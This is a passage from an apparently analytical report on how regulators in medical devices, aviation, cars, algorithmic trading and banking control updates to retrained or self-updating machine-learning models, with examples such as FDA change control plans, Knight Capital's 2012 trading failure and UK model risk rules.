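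The labelling should reflect the version the user has, including any site-specific changes. A device that must carry a unique identifier needs a new one for each new version or model. Another question in the guidance is how users will see version information when they review the device's outputs. If each output carried that information, an investigator could identify which version failed to raise an alarm.

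If a version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the plan should require the manufacturer to record the failure and withhold the change. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A record of failures would let an auditor see how many attempts failed before one passed.

The FDA gives rollback much less attention. The last question in a long appendix to the 2024 text is whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The guidance does not recommend keeping the old version or rehearsing a return to it.

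### How many devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 devices, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan. Of the 43 plans, 90% had a publicly reported list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way to notify users and 72% an impact assessment. Because the study concerns public reporting, some of the missing parts may exist in documents that the FDA has seen but the public has not.

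Among devices with a notification plan, 70% used labelling or instructions and 33% used messages in the device's interface. A nurse in intensive care is more likely to notice a message on the screen than a revised manual.

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. It found 170 devices with plans across all fields, including some without AI. Most of the planned changes to the radiology devices involved retraining, compatibility with more equipment or optimising the algorithm.

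The review scored public documentation for the 34 devices on an eight-point scale. Scores ranged from zero to eight and averaged five. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand. A hospital comparing two products may therefore be unable to find out when either model will change.

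*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update made under a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from chest scans. Some of the researchers work for its maker, IMVARIA. Version 1, which the FDA authorised in 2024, uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1.

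The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 identified 34 of the 83 and version 2 identified 37. The plan allowed sensitivity to fall by up to ten percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. Version 2 therefore passed comfortably, though the result does not show that it is better than version 1.

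The margin was generous because version 1 detected only 41% of cases in this group, so a loss of ten points would have meant detecting about a quarter fewer cases. The patients' records also came from collections that ended in 2018. Reusing the original test set allows a fair comparison between versions, but it provides little evidence of how either performs on today's patients and scanners.

### Faster updates and self-checking

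The main argument for these plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements. Such delays can harm patients if the new version would have caught more emergencies. A plan also commits the manufacturer to its tests before it sees the results. Otherwise, a company could judge a disappointing new version by whichever measure favored it most.

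The FDA partly concedes the objection that regulators cannot foresee every change. It considers most changes to a device's stated uses difficult to assess in advance, and recommends keeping plans specific. Narrow plans are easier to judge but cover fewer of the changes a manufacturer later wants to make. This may be one reason so few devices have a plan, although Dabek and colleagues could not identify the barriers.

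I find the objection about self-checking more serious.

Manufacturers decide for themselves whether a new version has followed the plan, and the FDA does not see the test results before release. If a manufacturer later makes another submission, it summarises the changes made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

Public data may not expose a bad update either. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events misses gradual decline in performance because such decline is not a reportable event. If an alarm missed 2% more episodes after an update, the change could go unnoticed unless someone compared the versions.

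Even the FDA's review of the original device does not catch every fault. *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), from the American Hospital Association, describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures cover AI devices, not updates made under a plan. Reviewing a plan is harder in one respect, because the FDA must judge versions that do not exist yet.

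Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has been updated under a plan the FDA approved in advance, the new device's manufacturer must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, so a bad update does not lower the standard for later products.

Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's version as the most developed reference point for the EU's pre-determined changes, since the Act does not specify how detailed these must be.

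### Infrastructure without a pre-market regulator

Much of a plan's content would suit a load balancer. An operator could set the data sources and the bounds on offsets in advance, and test each version on recorded emergencies that the developers cannot see. If the operator replaced the simulator that replays those emergencies, the update would fall outside the plan, much as it does with the new standard in the ventilator example.

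A plan would also reduce the time needed for human review. The operator with 2,000 models needed 500 hours a week to review every new version. If only 1% of versions fell outside the plan, reviewing those would take five hours a week, leaving plenty of time to examine the plan itself.

Some of the testing would be easier than in medicine. An operator can compare yesterday's traffic forecast with today's traffic, whereas confirming a diagnosis may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. But neighbouring network cells affect each other in a way that test patients do not, and weekly retraining quickly makes a test set less reliable. After a year, the operator would have tested 52 versions on the same recorded emergencies, so it would need to keep adding new recordings.

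The FDA's role as outside reviewer is harder to replace. The FDA can refuse a plan and act against a manufacturer that departs from an approved one. A car needs type approval before sale, but a load balancer can enter service without any regulator reviewing it. An operator that wrote, approved and enforced its own plan could lower the pass mark whenever a version failed.

For purchased models, the operator could take on part of the FDA's role by requiring a plan with each bid and making any departure from it a breach of contract. The operator would need staff who can judge the plan and a vendor willing to share the details. For models the operator trains itself, the second approver under the UK's telecom regulations could examine the plan, but that person may be a colleague under the same commercial pressure.

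A telecom or energy regulator could require operators to file plans for updating models whose failure could block emergency calls or cut off power. It could then check a sample of released versions against those plans, without approving each product before sale. Filing alone would create a useful record, but to do what the FDA does, the regulator would also need the expertise to assess the plans and the power to reject weak ones.

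## Aircraft and cars: fixed models and approved software updates

A medical device manufacturer with an authorised plan can release retrained versions without going back to the FDA. Aviation guidance, by contrast, assumes that a model stops learning before anyone approves it. Car manufacturers may update their software as often as they like, but UN rules require them to work out whether each update affects something the authorities approved.

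### Aviation approves a model that has stopped learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its main guidance on machine learning, *EASA Concept Paper* (Soudain, 2024), in March 2024. The guidance covers offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, and excludes online learning. It isn't binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

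A manufacturer can still retrain a frozen model by collecting data from flights, training a new version on the ground and seeking approval for it. The guidance includes no process for allowing a model to change itself between approvals.

The concept paper also sorts AI systems by how much they leave people to decide and do. At Level 1, the software assists and the person decides. At Level 2, the software can choose and carry out actions, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it. Like TM Forum's autonomy levels, these levels cover a system's actions, not updates to its model.

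Even frozen models are not yet allowed to do the most critical jobs. Aviation grades software and hardware from A, where a failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, to D, where the effects would be minor. EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at grade C or lower, and models that learn from unlabelled data only at grade D, because the methods for checking the latter are less mature.

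The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which is trained before use and then stays static, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA wants to assure the safety of each type separately and to introduce AI step by step, starting with simpler and less critical uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and creates no new duties. A model that engineers retrain and freeze every year would be a series of learned models, each of which needs its own assurance.

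Air traffic control is closer to the other infrastructure in this comparison, since it operates on the ground all day. According to the concept paper, EU rules already require changes to air traffic control hardware, software, procedures and staffing to go through the provider's change management process, with approval from the competent authority. Air traffic service providers must also assess the safety of each change. A retrained model that helps sequence arriving aircraft would fit the wording of these rules much better than a retrained load balancer fits telecom law, because the rules name software and require an assessment of safety as well as security.

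### The latest position

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, responding to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those specific requirements.

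The rulemaking builds on the 2024 concept paper, which leaves out online learning. The proposal responds to Section 2 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which mentions systems that continue to learn in its rule on feedback loops. But the Act's exception for changes planned in advance is in a different section, on conformity assessment, so aviation rules don't automatically include it. A manufacturer that wanted something like the FDA's plan would need EASA to create it.

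In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention online learning, and covering reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing models to keep learning in use. A model can learn by trial and error in a simulator, as Eskandarpour and Soleimani's load balancer did, and then be frozen before it is used in flight.

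Industry is writing a more detailed standard with the regulators' participation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing it together, so it has two names, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running models, expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so that a manufacturer could show it had met the rules by following the standard.

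SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, limits the standard's first issue to supervised offline learning and lists preventing online learning as one way to limit risk. It also excludes anything above grade C on aircraft. For air traffic systems, which use other scales, the draft permits one grade more than EASA's concept paper initially accepts. EASA could therefore decline an application from a manufacturer that followed the standard.

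The standard is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments to address, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

### Why a changed version needs new evidence

To certify a model, its developers define the conditions in which it must work, collect data that represent those conditions, train the model and test it on separate data. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour. The draft standard shows this process as a W-shaped diagram, with one V for designing and training the model and a second for putting it on its hardware.

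According to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), the description of the trained model passed from training to implementation contains the operations that the aircraft's computer must reproduce, but not the learning rate or the loss function, which guide training. The developers can then compare the installed model with the one they tested. If the installed parameters later changed, that comparison and the test results would no longer apply to the model on the aircraft.

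The draft standard's committee states, "Once deployed, an ML model is software". In its view, the model is then either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no category for a model that was correct but has since updated itself.

When ordinary aircraft software changes, its developers don't repeat every test. They analyse which parts the change can affect and retest those, because a programmer can often show that a change to one module doesn't affect another. Retraining a model, however, may alter every parameter slightly, so there may be no unchanged part whose old test results still apply. A retrained model that recognises runways could score higher overall than the old version and still fail in snow, much as the load balancer in the earlier example failed every emergency sample.

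Much of the earlier work can be reused when a model is retrained, including the requirements, the test procedures and most of the data. European rules also let approved design organisations approve minor changes to a certified design, while major changes need approval from EASA. A new version therefore does not necessarily have to be certified from scratch, although it is unclear which retrainings would count as minor.

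Flying the new version for a while would be a poor substitute for this evidence. Certification guidance for large aircraft allows a "major" failure, the kind associated with grade C, about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. By the 3/n rule, an airline would need 300,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the first target. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would take 60 days to log those hours and more than 1,600 years to log enough for the second target. If the model retrained weekly, the count would restart before the fleet reached the first target. This is why certification relies heavily on how the developers built and tested a particular version.

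Aviation does have one routine for frequent updates. Every 28 days, airlines load new data on runways, routes and radio frequencies without recertifying the aircraft. A manufacturer might ask for the same treatment for model parameters, since they are also data. But someone can check a runway's coordinates against a survey, while a single parameter in a neural network has no correct value and can be judged only by testing the whole model.

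### Cars: approving the update system

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in road vehicles. It took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Under type approval, an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells cars built to it. Regulation 156 adds a way to track how software changes affect that design.

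The manufacturer must first have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. The approval authority or its technical service audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the manufacturer still meets the requirements. Neither 3GPP's standard nor the EU's telecom rules provide this kind of binding change control with an outside auditor.

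For each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects an approved system, changes a value used in the approval, or adds or alters functions. The manufacturer must also identify how the updated system depends on others, confirm that the software suits the cars that will receive it, and record that the update has passed verification and validation. The regulation leaves the tests and pass marks for driving performance to the rules for each function and to the manufacturer. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

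The regulation defines a software update as a package that brings in a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. A retrained model delivered as a file should therefore count as an update even if the code has not changed, though telecom law does not settle that question.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to change the model in a system that steers a car within its lane. The system's approval states a maximum sideways acceleration.

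| Change | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| The new version may exceed the stated maximum | The manufacturer needs the authority's approval |
| The update adds automatic lane changes | The manufacturer needs approval for the new function |
| Retraining alters the steering, but every approved value stays the same | The manufacturer records its assessment and may release the version itself |
| The model adjusts its own parameters inside the car | Unclear, because there is no update package to assess |

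The third row probably covers most routine retraining. The regulation requires a process for the assessment but doesn't name a person who must approve each version, so software could do part of the assessment if the auditor accepted it. A manufacturer has a reason to conclude that an update leaves the approval unaffected, because the alternative takes longer. The audit of its procedures and the authority's power to inspect its records have to guard against this bias.

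### What the software number identifies

An identifier called the RXSWIN ties the software to the approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the function, so the software relevant to a steering approval under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard port in the car or, if the car doesn't store it, use the software versions that the manufacturer has declared.

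The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only when a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so several retrained versions of the lane-keeping model could share one. After a crash, an investigator who read only that number could not tell which version had been steering. The manufacturer's records should provide that information, because for each RXSWIN it must keep an auditable register of the software versions before and after every update, with data for checking that the files are genuine. O-RAN's artifact version is more precise because it changes with each retraining, but O-RAN has no approval authority that can demand such a register.

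### When an update installs correctly but drives worse

For updates sent over the air, Regulation 156 requires a car to be able either to restore its previous software after a "failed or interrupted" update or to enter a safe state. A safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk, which might mean that the car will not start. A manufacturer that chooses the safe state does not have to provide a way to restore the old version.

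This duty probably doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive worse. "Interrupted" plainly concerns installation, as do the neighbouring provisions, which require enough battery power to finish the update and a message telling the user whether it succeeded. "Failed" could arguably cover an update that makes the car brake for no reason, but the manufacturer would then have to keep the old version ready for as long as a fault might appear, and the regulation sets no such period.

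The manufacturer may still have to act under other duties, because the car must continue to conform to its approval and authorities can order a recall if the car is dangerous. The manufacturer could then restore the old software version if it had kept a copy, release a corrected version or switch the function off.

Tesla had this kind of failure in October 2021 in the United States, which doesn't apply Regulation 156. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, acts on defects afterwards. On 23 October Tesla sent new driver-assistance software to cars in a test programme. The update installed, but a communication fault between two chips could then cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla stopped the release within hours, returned cars to earlier software and began sending out a corrected version the next day. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and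 nearly all had the correction by 29 October. Although the fault was not in a retrained model, a bad model could make a car brake in the same way, and a rollback that works only after a failed installation wouldn't correct it.

A more recent recall shows that a fault can persist even when a company can update its cars quickly. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them pass school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo had already finished installing the remedy by 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes that school year, and reported that five came after Waymo released updates meant to solve the problem. In January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. A fast release has limited value if the testing before it doesn't reproduce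 the situation that went wrong, which here would mean covering many kinds of stopped school bus, on different roads and from different angles.

The UN has also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems, which drive the vehicle themselves instead of assisting a driver. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's forum for vehicle regulations for a vote that June. New UN regulations come into force at least six months after adoption, so this one could not bind manufacturers before the end of 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), have their safety management audited, and monitor and report how the system performs on the road. This monitoring could catch an update that installs correctly but makes the system drive worse, although only after the update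 was on the road.

### What it costs to keep a model fixed

A fixed model cannot adapt to drift. If an airport replaces its runway lamps with LEDs that look different to a camera, a model trained on the old lamps may recognise the runway less often until someone trains and approves a new model. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how applicants will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment. Under the concept paper, systems should also record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. Fixing the model therefore prevents unreviewed changes, but the operator still has to monitor it.

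Known faults can also persist, because the draft standard lets a model qualify with "Open Problem Reports", which list faults its developers have found but not yet corrected. This is normal for aircraft software and often sensible if the fault is harmless or crews can work around it, but leaving a more serious fault uncorrected prolongs the risk.

Suppose a fault causes one serious incident a month, and full approval of the correction takes six months. Six incidents would be expected during the wait. A shorter test would allow release within days, but would leave a 2% chance of a new fault that caused 100 incidents before anyone withdrew the correction. That risk amounts to an expected two incidents, so the quick release is better on average if the correction works.

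Weekly retraining is hard to justify on the same figures. Each release would carry the 2% risk again, and most would improve accuracy only slightly. Over 52 releases, the chance of at least one bad version would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%, and the expected number of incidents would be 104 a year. A fast route for urgent corrections is therefore easier to justify than continual updating, and an operator can adopt it without updating continually.

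Aviation regulators can also reduce the harm from waiting for an update by restricting a function. If the runway model fails in snow, the regulator can forbid its use in snow until a corrected version is ready. Crews then land as they did before the model existed. This requires crews to stay in practice and aircraft to keep their other instruments, which is easier to ensure while models are confined to grade C and below.

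### Which infrastructure could keep its models fixed

A fixed model suits a system whose surroundings change slowly, whose failures are serious and which has a non-AI fallback. In such a system, frequent retraining brings little benefit and a bad version does a lot of harm.

The equipment that disconnects a damaged power line within a fraction of a second is a good candidate for a fixed model. If a utility used a model there, it could fix the parameters, test them thoroughly and keep a conventional relay as a backup. Grid conditions would still change as solar and battery installations are added, because they supply current to a fault differently from large generators. But a utility knows when it will connect a big solar farm and could schedule a new version of the model for that date.

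A model that routes emergency calls is another candidate for fixed versions and approved updates. Call patterns shift over months, a fixed routing table can take over if the model fails, and a bad version could lead to deaths. An operator could release two or three versions a year, each with a named approver and a full set of tests on recorded emergencies. The operator would also have to keep any forecasting model that feeds the router unchanged, or test the two together.

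It is harder to tell whether a fixed model would suit ordinary load balancing. The performance lost by keeping a model fixed can differ even between two forecasts for the same network, as Liu and colleagues found with traffic volume and dropped calls. An operator could measure this loss for its load balancer by keeping an old version running in a few separate areas. If the old version still performed nearly as well as the current one after three months, weekly retraining would be adding risk for very little benefit.

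A utility's load forecaster could stay fixed for days, but probably not for years, because demand changes as customers install solar panels and buy electric cars. Intrusion and bot detection can hardly stay fixed for weeks, because attackers study the model and change their methods. For those systems, a company would do better to let the model change within fixed limits, such as the largest share of traffic it may block before a person has to check.

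## Algorithmic trading and banking: named approvers, revalidation and kill switches

The EU's NIS2 Directive counts banking and financial market infrastructure among its critical sectors, and a failure of card payments would affect most people within hours. A faulty trading algorithm mainly loses money, while a faulty model in an aircraft or an emergency-call router can kill people. However, finance has unusually specific rules on who may change an algorithm and how.

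### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that a technician had missed one server, that no second technician had checked the work, and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

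The missed server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on the old code. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran the old code. That code should have stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

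Knight Capital lost over $460 million in a trading error, about $10 million a minute, and nearly went bankrupt. The SEC fined it $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

Knight had released the code to a few servers at a time over several days. But the exchange's programme had not started, so presumably no live order carried the flag and the staged release could not have exposed the fault. On the morning of the failure, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails naming the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

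An automatic limit would have helped far more than a faster human response. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at their average rate of growth the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits.

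Knight's attempt at rollback made the problem worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, but flagged orders kept arriving and caused those servers to run the old code too. Knight had restored its old software without restoring the old inputs, and an operator could make the same mistake when rolling back a load balancer.

An earlier mistake at Knight is closer to a retraining failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise after the market opened on Monday, and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that system but had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. If a model retrains on stale data, the error stays in its parameters even after someone corrects the feed.

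### A named person must authorise substantial updates

The main EU rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which binds investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under Article 5, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or "substantial update" of a trading algorithm, so an automatic gate cannot make the decision alone. The duty covers algorithms that lead to the execution of orders, so a model that only suggests trades to a person can fall outside it.

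| Stage | What the firm must do | How this fits a self-updating model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check, away from live trading, that the algorithm does nothing unintended and works in stressed markets | Applies to a retrained version if it is a substantial update |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits beforehand on orders, positions, instruments and trading venues | The limits can hold whichever version is running |
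| Records | Record the date and nature of each material change, who made it and who approved it | Training data and test results are not on the list, and software may have made the change |
| Annual validation | Review all algorithms and the approval process, with an audit and senior management's approval | A model that retrains every trading day changes about 250 times between reviews |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Works for any version, but does not restore an old one |

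The kill function would have cancelled Knight's pending orders but not its completed trades. Firms must also be able to switch off an algorithm in stressed markets where necessary. The articles on testing, deployment and changes do not require a firm to keep the previous version of an algorithm.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, partly fills this gap. It requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, and a 2024 regulation under the Act adds fall-back procedures for changes that fail. But the Act refers to changes to software, hardware and similar components, so it is again unclear whether new parameters count.

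### Is every retraining a substantial update?

The 2017 regulation does not define a substantial update. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, offered a definition in February 2026 in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The briefing relies on the same approval, testing and validation articles and treats "substantial update" and "material change" as one category, which includes any change that could affect how an algorithm behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules.

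Read literally, that covers almost every retraining, since retraining is meant to change a model's behaviour. It is also wider than the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, which depends on a change's actual effects. Yet the same passage only suggests that firms consider retesting after changes such as "retraining or modifying machine learning components". A firm could take that softer wording to mean that a small recalibration (adjusting a model's parameters to newer data) needs no test. ESMA partly anticipates this by telling firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to an untested material change.

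Under the safer reading of the regulation, the designated person must authorise a scheduled retraining whenever it could noticeably change how the algorithm trades. For one algorithm that retrains every trading day, this means about 250 decisions a year, which is feasible. A firm with hundreds of algorithms would run short of reviewers, as a phone network would. An algorithm that learns during the trading day has no separate new version to authorise, so the designated person could approve only its learning method and limits. It is unclear from the regulation and the briefing whether that is enough.

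AI-based trading is not currently on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act does not resolve the question, and its exception for changes planned in advance does not apply.

### What supervisors found at trading firms

The FCA, which supervises UK financial markets, examined ten firms under the UK version of the regulation for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It found that most had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Others had no clearly documented definition, or had out-of-date policies. Firms generally released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

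Some firms also looked for material changes that staff had failed to class as material. The same check would be useful for retraining. A firm could sample the retrainings it had treated as minor, run the versions from before and after each one on the same market data, and count how many had substantially changed the algorithm's orders.

The review creates no new requirements. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, confirms that the regulator had used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has done something or will do it. The published findings do not discuss models that retrain themselves, and ESMA's briefing gives no figures on them. There is good evidence that many firms have a process for approving changes, but much less on whether automatic retraining goes through it.

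### UK banks and models that recalibrate themselves

Banks use models to estimate which borrowers will default, how much capital to hold and which payments are fraudulent. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, deals with self-updating models more directly than the trading rules. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It sets supervisory expectations, which are weaker than legal requirements but hard for a supervised bank to ignore. Since April 2026, under *LIAF01/26* (2026), the PRA has also expected these firms to assess against SS1/23 how they manage their stress-test models.

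SS1/23 defines dynamic models as those able to "adapt, recalibrate, or otherwise change autonomously in response to new inputs", including by recalculating their parameters. Banks should test material changes to a model, including changes to a dynamic model that become material over time, by comparing its output before and after the change with actual outcomes. KPMG (2023) explains that the regulator wants banks to assess the sum of these recalibrations over a sufficiently long period. The draft had a separate clause on dynamic recalibration, but the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023) merged it with the clause on model changes. A bank therefore can't argue, as a phone operator might, that recalibration is part of the model's normal operation.

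Suppose a bank's fraud model recalibrates every night, and the bank keeps a copy of the January version. In June, the bank runs both versions on the same month of payments, which included 1,000 frauds. Both catch 900 frauds, but the January version would have stopped 5,000 honest payments and the current one 15,000. Over 150 nights, each recalibration added an average of about 67 wrongly stopped payments to the monthly total, an increase that a comparison with the previous night's version could easily miss.

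The bank still decides what counts as material. The statement does not specify how often to make the comparison, or expressly require a bank to be able to restore an old version. It does call for an inventory that includes retired models, and says a retired model can serve as a "challenger" to compare with the current one, which gives banks a reason to keep old versions in working order.

Under SS1/23, the inventory should also show which models depend on others. When staff adjust a model that feeds another, they should assess the effect on the second model and tell its owners and users. If the adjustment is material, validators should examine both models. The clause on adjustments concerns changes that staff make to correct a model's limitations, so it may not cover automatic retraining. Extending it to retraining would address much of the problem in CERRE's hospital example, where one vendor's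 improved model disrupted the others.

Banks expected the statement to be demanding. Deloitte reports feedback that models that recalibrate frequently may be harder to oversee and review, and the trade press article *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI* predicted much more intensive monitoring. In October 2025, the regulator discussed how to apply SS1/23 to AI with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms, according to an official text reposted by RegAlert. In separate discussions on AI, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, which suggests that banks will keep interpreting the general wording themselves.

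### Independent validation

Under SS1/23, independent validation should be done by people who took no part in developing the model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. They examine the data, the assumptions and the developers' tests, and run further tests where necessary. They then make a recommendation to a separate committee or person with authority to approve the model. Validators need enough standing to take concerns to the board, and must report to different managers from the developers.

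This goes further than the UK telecom rule on a second approver, which two engineers on the same team could satisfy even if both wanted the new version released quickly. But validators are still the bank's employees or contractors, so they are less independent than a regulator such as the FDA.

SS1/23 expects the depth of a review to match the importance of the model and of the change. It also expects regular revalidation, which is usually less detailed than the first validation. Validators could hardly repeat a full review of a fraud model every night, so they could instead validate the retraining procedure and its automatic gate, then test a random sample of released versions on data the developers have never seen.

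### The United States replaces SR 11-7

From 2011, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which recommended reviewing each model at least once a year. The three federal banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, lets the timing of validation depend on factors such as how often and how much a model changes. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

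The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new guidance as more flexible, with a narrower definition of a model.

Under the guidance, a bank should generally validate a model before first using it, though a bank with an urgent need may use it before validation if it considers controls such as limited use or closer monitoring. The guidance does not specify when to validate a retrained version. It mentions recalibration mainly as a remedy for a model that performs badly, and little of it addresses models that recalibrate themselves.

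SR 26-2 keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. But it gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the bank's organisational structure, so it doesn't require the separate reporting lines expected under SS1/23. A small bank may find this sensible, but at a large bank it makes it easier for a manager who wants a model released to supervise the people checking it.

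The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI, so it applies to a credit model that retrains itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, which could lead to more specific guidance.

### What other infrastructure could copy

Requiring a named approver would be the easiest rule to transfer. A telecom or energy regulator could require one for every substantial update to a model that can cut off calls or power, and define "substantial" by how far the new version's outputs differ from the old one's on the same inputs. The change record could also follow the EU's list and add the model version, training data and test results.

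ESMA's briefing advises trading firms to make sure they can suspend an outsourced algorithm without the vendor's consent. CISA and its partners suggest that industrial operators agree with vendors on when the operator may disable AI features. ESMA's advice is stronger because it always leaves the decision with the firm using the algorithm.

Limits outside the model's control would also transfer well. ESMA expects "hard blocks" that traders can't override on their own, and wants limits on both a customer's whole order and the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into. A phone operator that limits each offset could also limit the total share of phones a load balancer may push out of a cell in an hour. This would limit the damage a badly retrained version could do before anyone noticed.

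The kill function is harder to copy outside trading. A single trading firm can normally cancel its orders and stop. It loses business, but other firms usually keep the market going, although trading becomes harder for everyone if many firms withdraw at once in a crisis. A company that routes emergency calls cannot safely switch off its model unless a fixed routing table is ready to take over. Banks have a similar problem with payments, because a bank that switches off its fraud model must let every payment through, hold them all or fall back on simpler rules.

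Someone also has to decide when to use the kill switch. Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they looked for the fault while the router kept trading. An operator should decide in advance which reading triggers a shutdown, who can order one if it does not happen automatically, and what will replace the model afterwards.

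## Does human review of updates work? The experiments

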